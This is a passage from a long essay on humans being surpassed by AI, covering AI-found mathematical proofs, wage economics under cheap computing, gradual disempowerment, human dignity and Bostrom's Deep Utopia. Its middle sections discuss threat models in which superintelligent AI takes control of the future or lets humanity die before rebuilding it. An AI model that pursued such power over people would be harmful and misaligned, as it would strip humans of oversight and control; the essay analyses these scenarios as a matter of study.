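Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI published separate proofs of another famous conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, so the earlier result was not a lucky accident. *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that the conjecture compares two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. A computer can find one, the determinant, with fairly few additions and multiplications. The proofs show that the other, the permanent, needs a number of steps that grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size.

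A person may also have been close to proving the Riemann hypothesis. Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, has a 900-page draft proof that he wrote without AI over almost 12 years. Other mathematicians are still working through it, and his former supervisor calls it credible. Alpöge and Claude needed about a month. Masullo's work is a reason to doubt that such problems are beyond the human mind, but it doesn't keep humans in first place. A person working with AI now finds proofs far faster than a person working alone, and the AI's share of the work is growing.

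### What mathematicians say is left for them

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped to verify the Riemann proof, said in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* that mathematicians know the proof is correct but don't know what it is. Claude also wrote an account in ordinary language, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages and Alpöge chose not to release it. Reading it at a page a minute for eight hours a day would take about 520 days.

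Many mathematicians think a proof that nobody understands misses the point of mathematics. Tao said they had learned "almost nothing mathematically" from the Riemann result, and compared the method to strip-mining, which takes the fruits and leaves the land barren. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, which quotes him, also cites a 1994 essay in which William Thurston judged mathematics by whether it helps people think more clearly. Eugenia Cheng went further and said the proof wasn't mathematics at all. In The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* she compares it to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest, a feat of engineering that has nothing to do with mountaineering.

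These judgements may be premature. Jonathan Keating of Oxford thinks OpenAI's earlier proof of a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, mostly combined ideas people had already considered, whereas the new proof seems to use completely different ideas. Mathematicians may need years to find out whether any of those in the new proof are original.

The computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz worked for much of her career towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that even good approximate answers to many optimisation problems are hard to compute. One of OpenAI's October results proved it. In messages that her husband quotes in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), she says the paper presenting the proof is so badly written that nobody could read it without AI, and that it relies on a bizarre new code. She still suspects that a more natural proof exists. But she can also imagine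 a future that is "heavenly" for people with creative ideas, in which AI helps them check and carry out those ideas.

Experts can come to understand a proof that AI helped produce if they have time to study it. In early November the startup Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, an 18-year-old problem about quantum computers. The theorem means that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about a large body of data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. The company had shown the proof to specialists before announcing it, and they worked out how to explain it. Scott Aaronson, who posed the problem with Andris Ambainis, considers the proof correct but doesn't fully understand it, according to UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*.

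Some researchers now describe their role as checking and editing work by AI. On 23 November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a method for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total weight (such as length) that connects every point in a network. The method makes no random choices, and its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network, a combination researchers had sought for decades. Khanna, Putterman and Song wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", and that they had verified, simplified and clarified the result.

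STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules for 2027 because its committee says AI has made it much easier to write about important problems without understanding them. Authors may use AI, but each paper needs a video in which one of them explains the work, and nobody may submit more than five papers. The public list still showed 1,665 submissions in November, about twice as many as in previous years. The committee now tests whether an author understands the paper rather than who had the ideas, which a video can't show.

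Explaining may not remain a human speciality either. When Moshkovitz couldn't follow the Unique Games paper, she asked an OpenAI model what the paper claimed, and the model pieced the answer together from several places in the text. And people become good enough to guide or explain research by doing research. Mint's *Learning on the job is crucial for certain professions* reports that a young mathematician, Stadlmann, published a new result on the gaps between primes, and several AI companies announced stronger ones within days. Tao was relieved that she had published first, but feared for the future of his field.

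Even in mathematics, machines have not overtaken people at everything. An elliptic curve is given by an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ + *Ax* + *B*, and its rank is the number of independent families of solutions in which *x* and *y* are whole numbers or fractions. People took 18 years to raise the record rank from 28 to 29. Alpöge and the cryptographer Ava Howell then gave Claude a fairly simple prompt and within days found curves of rank at least 30 and at least 31, according to Spektrum's *Zahlentheorie*. The record has since reached 32. But Quanta Magazine reported in *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (November 2026) that the searches used a technique Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. AI took a human method further than people had, but the deeper question of whether ranks can grow without limit remains open.

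An AI's skill in mathematics may also be a poor guide to its skill elsewhere. Understanding AI suggests that a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. A model can practise proofs millions of times and learn immediately which ones work, but it can't practise planning weddings that way. Physics has a similar obstacle, because someone has to test its conclusions by experiment.

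### The economy: what a worker is worth

Few people prove theorems for a living, so most jobs would be unaffected if AI surpassed humans at it. In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo considers what would happen if computers could do all economically valuable work. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which the economy needs to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it could do without. Producing energy is bottleneck work, while performing in a theatre is probably supplementary. In this scenario, machines take over all the bottleneck work as computing power expands. People may keep some of the supplementary work, but their wages move towards the value of the computing power that could replace them.

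In a simple version of the model, output is *A* × (*C* + *cL*), where *C* is the amount of computing, *L* is the number of workers, *c* is the computing needed to do one worker's job, and *A* is the output from each unit of computing. One more worker adds *A* × *c* to output, so that is the wage. Labour's share of income is *cL*/(*C* + *cL*), which tends to zero as *C* grows.

Suppose a chip rents for $2 an hour, and ten such chips can do an accountant's work at the accountant's speed. No employer would pay an accountant more than $20 an hour, or $40,000 for a year of 2,000 hours. Now suppose a country has 100 million workers, all as easy to replace as the accountant, and the rent stays the same however many chips there are.

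| Computing available | Total output per year | Paid to workers | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to 100 million workers | $8 trillion | $4 trillion | 50% |
| Equal to 1 billion | $44 trillion | $4 trillion | 9% |
| Equal to 10 billion | $404 trillion | $4 trillion | 1% |
| Equal to 100 billion | $4,004 trillion | $4 trillion | 0.1% |

Nobody's pay has fallen in this example, but the workers have become unimportant to output. With computing equal to 10 billion workers, output would fall by only 0.5% if half of them stopped working, whereas the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped today. Restrepo's title refers to this difference.

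The steady wage depends on extra computing always having an equally valuable use, so that its rent doesn't fall. If computing became cheaper at the recent pace, with each dollar buying 1.5 times as much every year, the $20 wage would fall to about 35 cents after ten years. Better software would also lower the wage, to $2 if a single chip could do the accountant's work. Hanson's ems drive wages down in a similar way. Computing has been getting cheaper for decades, so a falling wage looks more likely than a steady one, unless demand for computing starts to grow faster than supply.

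Many economists would reply that people can always find work because of comparative advantage, the principle that both sides can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Noah Smith, an economics writer, applied it to AI in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). Suppose a powerful computer can earn $200 an hour designing drugs, or answer calls ten times as fast as a call-centre worker. Using it for an hour of calls means giving up $200 to save ten hours of the worker's time, or $20 per hour saved. A company therefore gains by hiring the worker for anything under $20 an hour.

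The principle is sound, but it implies only that people will have something to sell. If the next computer can handle a thousand hours of calls in an hour, and can still earn $200 an hour designing drugs, the most a company would pay a person to take calls falls to 20 cents an hour. The wage stays high only while computing is scarce and much more valuable in other uses than in the worker's job. Managing a slow worker who makes mistakes also costs money, and that could easily exceed the 20 cents of computing the worker saves each hour.

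People also need land, food and energy, and machines could outbid them for all three. Smith accepts that competition for energy is a danger and suggests that governments might have to limit AI's energy use. Horses still had a comparative advantage in some tasks after the tractor arrived, but their work no longer paid for their feed. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960.

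Unlike horses, humans own property and can vote. Owners of computing could live off their capital, like Hanson's retired humans, and a government could tax their income to support everyone else. As long as these rights last, people could lose their economic importance without becoming poor.

### Power: gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, a researcher at Charles University in Prague, and five co-authors argue that humans could lose control of the future without any AI rebelling or seizing power. Institutions serve people partly because people vote, buy things and complain, and partly because institutions need human workers to function. This second reason would fade as machines took over the work.

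Companies have to offer acceptable pay and conditions to attract staff, and make things people want to attract customers. If wages disappear, most people have less to spend, and production shifts towards whatever the owners of capital, or the machines themselves, buy.

Governments also depend on people. Personal income tax and social security contributions make up about half of all tax revenue in the average OECD country. Rulers who got their revenue from data centres and used robots as police would have less reason to educate their citizens or keep them content. Elections might continue, but officials who relied on AI to draft and explain laws would find it hard to overrule its advice, and voters would find it even harder.

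Culture has also depended on humans to make it and pass it on, so an idea that killed everyone who held it would die out with them. When machines write most of the news, songs and arguments, and talk mainly to other machines, ideas can spread without being good for people, or even interesting to them. Many people already spend hours a day talking to AI companions, whose makers profit from holding users' attention.

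Changes in each area would speed up the others. Companies that profit from automation can pay for lobbying that keeps it legal, and a culture that AI helps to create may make it seem normal to hand more decisions to AI. A country that tried to keep humans in charge of its economy would risk falling behind its rivals, so the state would be under pressure not to restrain the market, even if people wanted it to. Each step could look sensible to the person taking it, because a hospital that lets AI make its diagnoses saves lives and a minister who ignores good advice from a machine makes worse decisions.

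Oil states offer a partial test, since their governments can fund themselves from oil instead of taxes. Several Gulf monarchies give citizens generous benefits and little say in politics, as Kulveit and his colleagues would expect. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. A 2011 study by the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found that reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. Governments' need for their citizens helped create strong institutions, but those institutions can apparently survive when some of that need goes away. It is less clear that they could survive the loss of all of it, because even the richest oil state still needs people as soldiers, police and doctors.

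### Could aligned AI speak for people?

The main reply to Kulveit and his colleagues is that aligned AI could represent people's interests. Everyone might have an assistant that reads each law, compares each contract, and warns when a policy threatens its owner, which would make ordinary people far better informed than they are now. If the slide into disempowerment were bad for nearly everyone, millions of loyal assistants should notice it early and could help their owners agree on a way to stop it. On this view, gradual disempowerment is mostly a failure of alignment, and solving alignment would prevent it.

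The reply is strong against accidents nobody wants, but weaker where people's interests conflict. An AI that is perfectly loyal to a company's shareholders will still advise them to replace the staff. An assistant can also do only as much as its owner's position allows. Even the best lawyer can't get much for a client who has no money, no vote and nothing the other side needs. Competition is another difficulty, since a firm or army that slows down to consult people may lose to one that doesn't, even when every AI on both sides does exactly what its owner asks.

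Aligned assistants could help people write protections into law while people still have votes, property and work that others need. Once those are gone, the assistants could only appeal to the goodwill of whoever holds power.

People can hand over decisions without losing power for good. Airline passengers depend on the pilot for their lives, but they can fly with someone else next time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes delegation from permanent disempowerment by whether people still have a realistic way to regain their influence. People who can replace an AI system, overrule it and change the institutions that run it have only delegated. They are permanently disempowered when none of these would work, and by this definition that could happen while everyone was alive and rich.

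### Permanent but comfortable

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this combination is a likely outcome if AI development continues on its present course. People have mostly treated animals badly because they could get something out of them, as in factory farming, or because protecting them took a lot of resources. Advanced superintelligences would have no use for human labour or bodies, so they would have no reason to exploit anyone. Protecting humanity would take almost none of their resources. The post estimates that about 4 billion galaxies are within reach, so AIs could leave the whole Milky Way to humans and still have nearly all of them.

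AIs would then need only a slight concern for humanity. The post compares this to how people might treat a civilisation of intelligent octopuses, which most wouldn't want to die out if saving it took few resources and was safe. AI trained on human writing might pick up at least that much goodwill. Humans could then live extremely well within their allotted share, with superintelligent help to run it, but they would still have lost nearly everything else they might have reached. A small share of matter limits how far human minds could grow and, in the very distant future, how long they could last.

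Some readers found the argument too hopeful. One borrowed an analogy from Yudkowsky: the Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so machines collecting sunlight in space could leave us our share as easily as someone with $100 billion could give away $45, but billionaires don't give $45 to everyone who wants it. The post's defenders replied that people do spend some money on endangered species and historic sites, and that humanity as a whole would be a much more conspicuous cause than any one stranger. Both points are fair, but the comparison with endangered species isn't very comforting, since many of them survive in zoos and none had a say in the conditions they live under.

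Another reader pointed out that small differences in what the AIs value could change the outcome. If they cared slightly less about humanity than about some other use for its resources, humans would die out, but if they cared slightly more, they would probably share some power. The post's answer is that AIs competent enough to keep their own values stable would also keep whatever goodwill they started with.

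The greatest danger may come early, while the machines are still on Earth and could use its surface for factories. The post's author conceded in the discussion that a stingy superintelligence might let humanity die and rebuild it later from genetic data and internet archives. Everyone now alive would then be dead, even though what the post calls the future of humanity would continue.

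## Why does being surpassed trouble people, and should it?

Many people would mind being surpassed by machines even if the machines left them safe, rich and free of old age. Some of this unease is a reasonable fear of what more powerful minds might do, but some of it seems closer to hurt pride. Writers have often compared it to how people reacted when earlier discoveries gave humans a humbler place in nature.

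### Freud's three blows

The best-known comparison comes from Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis, who argued in *One of the difficulties of psycho-analysis* (Freud, 1920; first published in 1917) that science had wounded humanity's self-love three times. Copernicus removed the Earth from the centre of the universe, a position people had taken as a sign that they ruled it. Darwin showed that humans descend from animals, after people had denied that animals could reason and claimed a divine origin for themselves. Psychoanalysis then showed that much of the mind is unconscious, so that the conscious self "is not master in its own house". Freud thought this last wound hurt most.

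Later writers added machines to the list. The historian Bruce Mazlish argued in *The Fourth Discontinuity* (1993) that people would have to stop believing in a sharp divide between themselves and their machines, as they had with animals. In *The Fourth Revolution* (2014), the philosopher Luciano Floridi put Turing fourth because his work ended the belief that only humans can process information intelligently.

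Superintelligence could take power away from people, whereas the earlier blows changed what people believed about themselves without reducing their power. Copernicus's book in 1543 didn't weaken any farmer's control over his fields. Freud himself wrote that humans had achieved a "dominating position" over animals before they began to claim a separate nature, so Darwin refuted the claim without ending the dominance. The new sciences even made people more powerful, since understanding orbits allowed them to launch satellites. If superintelligence ended human dominance, people couldn't get it back by adjusting to a new idea.

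It is also unclear how much the first blow hurt. The philosopher Kahane (2013) notes in *Our Cosmic Insignificance* that the centre of the old universe was not a place of honour. Dante put hell inside the Earth, with Satan at the centre. Believers also ranked humans far below God and often below angels, so for much of history people took it for granted that greater minds existed. But they usually believed that the greatest of these minds cared about them, which nobody can yet assume about a machine.

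Freud's third blow is the closest to what AI might do, because it concerns control. He compared the conscious self to an absolute ruler who relies on reports from his highest officials and never goes down to hear the people. Someone who got all their news and advice from AI would be in a similar position. But learning about the unconscious didn't reduce anyone's control over themselves, because the unconscious had been there all along. Freud hoped the knowledge would help patients regain some control.

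### Heads in the sand

Turing (1950) discussed the same feeling in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, as part of his reply to nine objections to the idea that machines could think. The objection he called "heads in the sand" is that the consequences of thinking machines would be too dreadful, so we should hope and believe that machines cannot think. Turing thought that people seldom put it so openly but that most of those who consider the question feel it. He expected the feeling to be strongest among intellectuals, because they value thinking more than others do and are more likely to base their belief in human superiority on it. He thought the argument too weak to need refuting and suggested that its supporters seek consolation instead, perhaps in the transmigration of souls.

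Turing was right that a technology's dreadful consequences are no evidence that it's impossible. But they can be a good reason not to build it, and he didn't address that in his joke.

Turing took the feeling more seriously in a BBC talk of May 1951, *Can Digital Computers Think?* He said that even if people could keep the machines subservient, perhaps by turning off the power at strategic moments, "we should, as a species, feel greatly ...". Pigs or rats might also overtake us one day, he said, but nobody worries about that because it would take millions of years. He expected machines to overtake us within a thousand years, if they did so at all.

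Turing said that speakers on the subject usually finished with a "grain of comfort", a claim that no machine could ever imitate some human ability, such as writing good English. He declined to offer any such comfort because he believed there were no such limits.

### If the machines were kind

Turing used the example of the power switch to set the danger aside and consider what is left. Similarly, we can suppose that the machines are wholly benevolent and certain to stay that way. Nobody would then need to fear extermination, poverty or cruelty, but some of the other complaints would remain.

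Humans would lose rank even to kind machines, because a kind machine can be as clever as a cruel one. For most individuals, though, this is an odd loss, because their place among people would not change. The four-billionth best mathematician in the world would fall below the machines but would still be four-billionth among people. The loss would be most visible for the few at the top, which fits Turing's remark about intellectuals.

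People also seem to care more about their place in a small group than in a large one. In experiments published in 2009, the psychologists Ethan Zell and Mark Alicke told people that they had come fifth or sixth out of ten on a test, and split the ten into a stronger and a weaker group of five. Those told they were fifth, last in the stronger group, rated themselves lower than those told they were sixth, first in the weaker group. If people think of machines as a separate group, being below them may hurt very little. It may hurt more if the machine is a colleague, or an assistant on their phone that answers every question better than they could.

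People can also take pride in being surpassed by something they made. Boyd asks in *Offloading Ourselves*, published in *The New Atlantis*, whether turning sand into machines that begin to surpass us should exalt us or humble us further. The engineers could reasonably feel exalted. So could other people, to a lesser degree, since the machines learned from what millions of them wrote.

The loss of understanding is partly a danger, because people who can't follow a decision can't tell whether it harms them. Few people can explain how their phone works, but some experts can, and they check one another. With superintelligence, perhaps nobody could explain how things work, as has already happened with one famous proof that mathematicians know to be correct but can't follow. Benevolent machines would remove the worry about harm, and could explain a great deal, as a teacher can give a child a true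 account of gravity without equations. Some things would probably still be too complicated for any human mind. A person who wanted above all to know how the world works would have lost something real, while many others might hardly notice.

In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argued that people who depend on another's goodwill are unfree, even if they are guaranteed kind treatment. He was writing about human masters. A slave whose master never interferes is still a slave, he argued, because the master could interfere at any time and the slave has good reason to flatter him.

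Having a kind master is bad in large part because he might change his mind, or die and leave his slaves to a crueller heir. A machine whose goals could never change would not pose that risk, and nobody would need to flatter it. But people would still not make the decisions. A patient whose devoted and brilliant doctor always knew best, and never accepted a refusal, would lack the control over his own life that most adults want. A benevolent machine might therefore give people the final say over their own lives, but they would have it only with the machine's permission.

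In practice nobody could be certain that a machine would keep treating people well, so depending on one is mainly a question of safety. Ranking below one has little to do with safety.

### Mattering less

The remaining worry is that humans would no longer be important. Kahane's essay, the most careful account of what that could mean, begins by distinguishing value from significance.

A thing's intrinsic value depends only on what the thing itself is like, so its surroundings can't change it. Pain is as bad in an infinite universe as in a small one. A thing's significance is how much attention it deserves, which also depends on what else of value is in view. If you witness a terrible accident, a stain on your suit no longer deserves attention, though the stain is as bad as it was before. An event that fills pages of the local newspaper may get a footnote in a history of the county and no mention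 in a history of the country.

This explains why the night sky makes people feel insignificant, since they picture themselves competing for attention with billions of galaxies. Kahane thinks this is a mistake, because nearly all of that space contains nothing of value. One sufferer may be easy to overlook in a crowd of others, but someone suffering alone deserves the same attention in an enormous empty hall as in a cupboard.

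What matters, then, is whether anyone else is out there. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Humans have value, because they can feel, think and love.
2. They have more of it than other animals on Earth.
3. Empty space, stars and rocks have none, or very little.
4. If there is no comparable life elsewhere, humans have most of the value in the universe and are immensely significant.
5. If there are many other civilisations, human significance is far smaller, and smaller still if their achievements make ours look slight.

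Almost everyone accepts the first premise. The second is more controversial, since some people think that only the capacity to feel counts, though most of them would still agree that humans have a wider range of feelings than mice do. A possible objection to the third is that canyons and nebulae are beautiful even if nobody sees them. Kahane replies that the universe contains so much unseen beauty that, if it counted for much, it would outweigh all human suffering, which is absurd.

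The last step concerns humanity's share of all value. If there were a million civilisations, each as valuable as ours, humanity would have a millionth of the total instead of nearly all of it, but no human life would have become worse.

Kahane's essay discusses aliens and God but not machines. It would apply to machines only if they had value of their own. He names both feeling and rational thought as possible sources of value but doesn't try to settle whether rational thought is enough by itself, so a machine that reasons but feels nothing might or might not count.

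### As good as before

An obvious reply is that a life can become less significant while staying just as good. Danaher (2013), in *Are we cosmically insignificant?*, holds that the size of the universe doesn't take away the value of things that are intrinsically valuable. Crowding doesn't take it away either. A first child is worth no less after a second is born, even though the first child's share of the parents' attention is halved.

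The reply is sound for intrinsic value, which is most of what people care about. But Kahane thinks rarity can also add value, as it does for the fragments of an antique statue when nothing else like them survives. If humans are alone, he argues, their rarity makes them significantly more valuable, and they would lose much of that extra value if other minds appeared.

Being surpassed could also have practical effects, because significance concerns attention and attention is limited. Kahane quotes the poet Walt Whitman, who spent a week among wounded soldiers and wrote to his mother that nothing people call trouble seemed worth talking about. A powerful mind responsible for trillions of others might come to see human troubles in the same way. It need not, since parents look after their own children first without believing that those children are the most important in the world. Whether it did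 would depend on its goals, which brings back the question of danger.

Individuals have already lost the kind of significance at stake. Each of us is one of eight billion, and Kahane concludes that other people make us insignificant far more than the stars do. Most people live with this quite happily. He adds that supreme importance would be nothing to boast about, because humans would only have surpassed lifeless matter. It would also be a heavy responsibility, since humanity's extinction might leave nothing of value anywhere.

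The arrival of other valuable minds would lighten that responsibility. It would also make human extinction a smaller loss to the universe as a whole, though no smaller for the people who died. The philosopher Joshua Glasgow goes further in *The Significance Impulse* (2024), arguing that our cosmic unimportance doesn't matter.

### How people react to clever machines

Psychologists have begun to study whether AI changes people's idea of what it is to be human. Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, then both at Stanford, became interested when the program AlphaGo was beating the world's best Go players. They noticed that people discussing the news often brought up what AI still couldn't do.

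*In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes a test of this that used 20 human attributes, ten that AI seemed to share, such as using language and logic, and ten that seemed distinctively human, such as humour, morality and love. A survey of 200 people broadly confirmed the division. The respondents rated humans above AI on all 20, including computation, although computers had been far better at arithmetic for decades.

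About 800 other people then read an article, either about the AI revolution or about the remarkable attributes of trees, and rated how essential each attribute is to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to the attributes that distinguish humans from machines. Santoro and Monin called this the "AI effect", and found it again when they just told people that AI was improving. They had also expected people to downgrade the attributes that machines share, but this didn't happen, and readers thought logic was as central to being human as before. The five studies had 5,111 participants in all.

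So people seem to give more weight to the attributes that are still distinctively human, without giving less to those they share with AI. This reaction is fairly mild, and the studies measured opinions just after people had read a short text, not lasting distress. These human attributes may not stay distinctive, now that chatbots make jokes and many users think they have personalities. Santoro and Monin ask whether people will get used to AI's advances or keep finding new ways to set themselves apart.

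Judgements of art show a similar pattern. *Moving the Goal Posts* found that after the release of ChatGPT, people in Reddit's art forums and reviewers on the art site Artnet gave more weight to criteria that don't apply to AI. This could have had other causes, since much else changed in those years. But in a preregistered experiment, people who had first judged a sculpture made by AI also relied more on such criteria when they then judged one made by a person.

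In *Defending humankind* (2023), Millet, Buehler and colleagues found that people like the same artwork less, find it less creative and feel less awe when its label credits an AI. The difference is larger among people who believe that only humans can be creative, which Millet and colleagues take as a sign that people are defending a threatened worldview. That may be part of it, but people also think less of a painting when they learn that a human forged it, so caring about who made a work, and why, isn't necessarily defensive.

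Other research suggests that machines can lower people's opinion of one another. According to *AI-induced dehumanization*, people credit a machine that has social and emotional skills with a humanlike mind, though not a fully human one, and their view of real people then shifts towards their view of the machine. LSE's *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse* reports that people who had seen robots behave emotionally, for example by dancing, were more likely to support replacing workers' meals with shakes or housing workers in capsule dormitories. In another study, people who had encountered emotionally intelligent AI were less likely to avoid companies known for mistreating their staff.

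The effect reversed when the robot was plainly unlike a person. PsyPost describes a version in which the dancing robot could also see infrared, ultraviolet and X-rays, and people who watched it saw other humans as more human. This hints that a machine's resemblance to people harms their view of one another more than its superiority does. But X-ray vision is not superior intelligence, and a superintelligence could easily combine strange abilities with a warm and familiar manner.

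Opinion polls are of little help here. Most ask whether AI is dangerous or developing too fast, and someone could answer yes to both without minding that a machine was smarter than people.

### Worth that does not depend on intelligence

If human worth rested on being the cleverest, superintelligence would destroy it. Several traditions hold that it never did.

One argument in the Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence, is that AI can perform tasks but can't think, because human intelligence also involves a body, relationships with others, and openness to truth and goodness. This is partly a claim about what machines can do, so further progress could weaken it. The note says only that AI can't "currently" replicate moral discernment.

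The other argument would still apply however far AI progressed. The Vatican holds that a person's worth depends on an inherent dignity that comes from being created in the image of God, not on skills, achievements or success. On this view, an unconscious person, an unborn child and an old person who is suffering all have this dignity in full, so someone whom a machine outperforms at everything has it too.

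The same document calls intelligence an essential part of how humans are made in God's image. This might suggest that a cleverer being would be a better image, but the document uses "rational" to describe the whole of human nature, including the ability to love and choose, and holds that people have this nature whether they use their reason well or badly.

Pope Leo XIV addressed this theme in his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*. When he presented it in May, he said that human beings "always transcend the sum of their achievements" (USCCB, *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*, 2026).

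People who don't believe in God need another foundation for human dignity. The Vatican points to human rights as common ground, and the Universal Declaration of 1948 states, without giving a religious reason, that all human beings are born equal in dignity. Immanuel Kant had offered a secular argument in 1785. Whatever has a price, he wrote, can be replaced by something of equal value, but a being that can act morally has a dignity above any price. On this view, an accountant whose work is taken over by a cheaper machine loses no dignity, because only the work had a price.

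Kant's view leaves open whether a being with far greater powers of reason would have more dignity. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American political philosopher John Rawls answered that equal justice is owed to everyone who has the capacity for a sense of justice and for a view of what makes a life good, and that those who have more of this capacity are owed no more. He compared this to the points inside a circle, which are all equally inside it even though some are nearer the centre. On this view, people would still be owed equal justice even if a superintelligence had far more of this capacity than they do.

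It is unclear whether some humans fall inside the circle. Rawls held that the potential for these abilities is enough, which covers babies, but he admitted that people who permanently lack that potential present a difficulty. The Vatican's account includes them. A secular account could include them by giving moral weight to anyone who can suffer, but then animals would count too, and a machine with much deeper feelings might count for more than a person.

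A harder problem is that there may be more than one level of moral status. Most people think that a mouse's pain matters but that a person has rights a mouse doesn't. Since they already accept one step up in status, they can't rule out another above it, whose members could be justified in treating humans roughly as humans treat mice. In 2009 the philosopher Allen Buchanan argued, about biologically enhanced humans, that greater abilities wouldn't create a higher status, because personhood is a threshold and everyone above it has equal status. Nobody has yet described an ability that would justify a second threshold, but humans may be as unable to conceive of one as mice are to conceive of personhood.

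## What would give life purpose if machines did everything better?

Equal dignity wouldn't give people anything to do. Much of what they do now is worth doing only because somebody has to do it. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what would still be worth doing if nobody had to do it. The book assumes that everything else has gone well, with safe machines, abundant wealth and a technologically mature civilisation.

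Bostrom ranks utopias by how many problems they solve. The mildest kind has better government and customs. A post-scarcity utopia has plenty of everything, though people still work to produce it. Cuthbertson's *AI and the meaning of life* gives the example of the Land of Cockaigne, which medieval peasants dreamed of, with its walls of sausage and a sky that rained cheese. In a post-work utopia, machines do all the jobs. In a post-instrumental one, nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose, paid or unpaid. Smith's *Nick Bostrom’s Deep Utopia* illustrates the difference with Bill Gates, who doesn't need a job but still has to brush his teeth. In a post-instrumental utopia, his teeth would be clean before he noticed they were dirty. In the last kind, the "plastic" utopia, people can also reshape their bodies and minds as they like.

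### Shallow and deep redundancy

Bostrom calls the loss of all jobs "shallow redundancy" and thinks people could cope with it. *Book review*, a post on the forum site GreaterWrong, highlights his comparison to childhood and retirement, two stages of life without jobs that few people regard as failures. He proposes a culture of leisure, in which schools would teach children to enjoy art, sport, nature and conversation instead of preparing them for employment. A few jobs might survive because people want a human to do them, such as those of priests, prostitutes and politicians (Bi, 2025, *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom*).

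People have been slow to choose leisure. The economist John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930 that within a century people would scarcely need to work. Bostrom guesses that they work perhaps 25% less than they did then, and that they have used most of their extra wealth to buy more, often to outdo the neighbours. But the desire to outdo others wouldn't preserve jobs. Someone who wants the world's longest yacht can't earn it by working if machines do all work better and more cheaply.

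"Deep redundancy" would also take away the reasons for most of what people do in their free time. Hammerton's (2024) review of *Deep Utopia* gives two of Bostrom's examples: tiny robots could exercise people's bodies while they slept, and brain editing could teach them anything without study. Parents might be redundant too, because a superintelligence could build a better parent than any human. Every hour of what Bostrom calls "DIY parenting" might then do the child a little harm.

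Suppose Anna wants to learn Italian. She might want to get a job in Milan, talk to her husband's grandmother, keep her memory sharp, or read Dante in the original. If machines did all the work, she wouldn't need Italian for a job. A perfect translating earpiece would let her talk to the grandmother, and a drug would keep her memory sharp. Her wish to read Dante would remain a reason the longest, because nobody can read him in Italian without knowing Italian. But if a machine could write the language straight into her brain, she would have no practical reason to spend several hundred hours in class.

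That last step is much harder than the others. Bostrom told Bi that the machine would have to read the state of billions or even trillions of synapses and work out what they encode. It would then have to find changes that add the new skill without damaging Anna's memories or personality, and physically make those changes. He considers this a task for a mature superintelligence. steve.blog (2024) objects that people will have to live with very capable AI long before anyone can edit a brain, and that the book spends most of its length on the remoter problem. This complaint about emphasis is fair, since there may be a long period in which Anna doesn't need to know Italian but would still have to study to learn it.

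### Bostrom's layers of answer

Bostrom has five answers, which he calls rings of defence. Each is for people who find the previous ones insufficient.

The first is pleasure. Technicians could give Anna the joy of speaking fluent Italian even if she didn't know the language. Bostrom thinks people sneer at such pleasure too quickly because they picture a drug addict on a dirty mattress, and he suspects that pleasure may be the most important single good in any utopia.

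Someone who wants more than a pleasant feeling could have experiences with rich content. Anna might accept the brain edit and then read the *Divine Comedy* with a better ear than any living scholar's, taking pleasure in something that really is beautiful. She would still be a spectator, so the third answer is activity that people value for itself rather than for what it produces. She could make puns in Italian, argue about football and write sonnets, even though machines would write better ones.

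The fourth answer, "artificial purpose", adds something to strive for. Anna refuses the brain edit and sets out to pass an advanced exam within two years by study alone. Bostrom compares this to golf. Carrying a ball to 18 holes would be easy, so golfers make using a club part of the goal. Anna must likewise make avoiding shortcuts part of hers.

His last answer is that other people can give us purpose. Suppose the grandmother had to learn English the slow way when she emigrated, and would love Anna to do the same with Italian. If Anna cares about her grandmother, she has a reason to study that she didn't make up. No machine can do it for her, because her grandmother wants Anna to make the effort herself. Traditions work the same way. A community that sent robots to perform its rituals would not be keeping its traditions alive.

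In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom adds that people would start to notice what he calls quiet values, such as honouring their ancestors or giving their lives a beautiful shape. He compares these values to stars, which are there all day but can't be seen until the sun goes down. The sun stands for the urgent business of preventing pain and injustice.

### The Grasshopper

The philosopher Bernard Suits anticipated the idea of artificial purpose in *The Grasshopper* (1978). Ludwig Wittgenstein had doubted that all games have something in common, and Suits replied by defining playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

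His fuller version has four parts: a goal that can be described without mentioning the game, such as being at the top of a mountain; permitted means of reaching it; rules that forbid more efficient means; and players who accept those rules because the rules make the activity possible. A climber who could have taken a helicopter is playing a game, but a refugee who crosses the mountain on foot because soldiers have closed the road is not.

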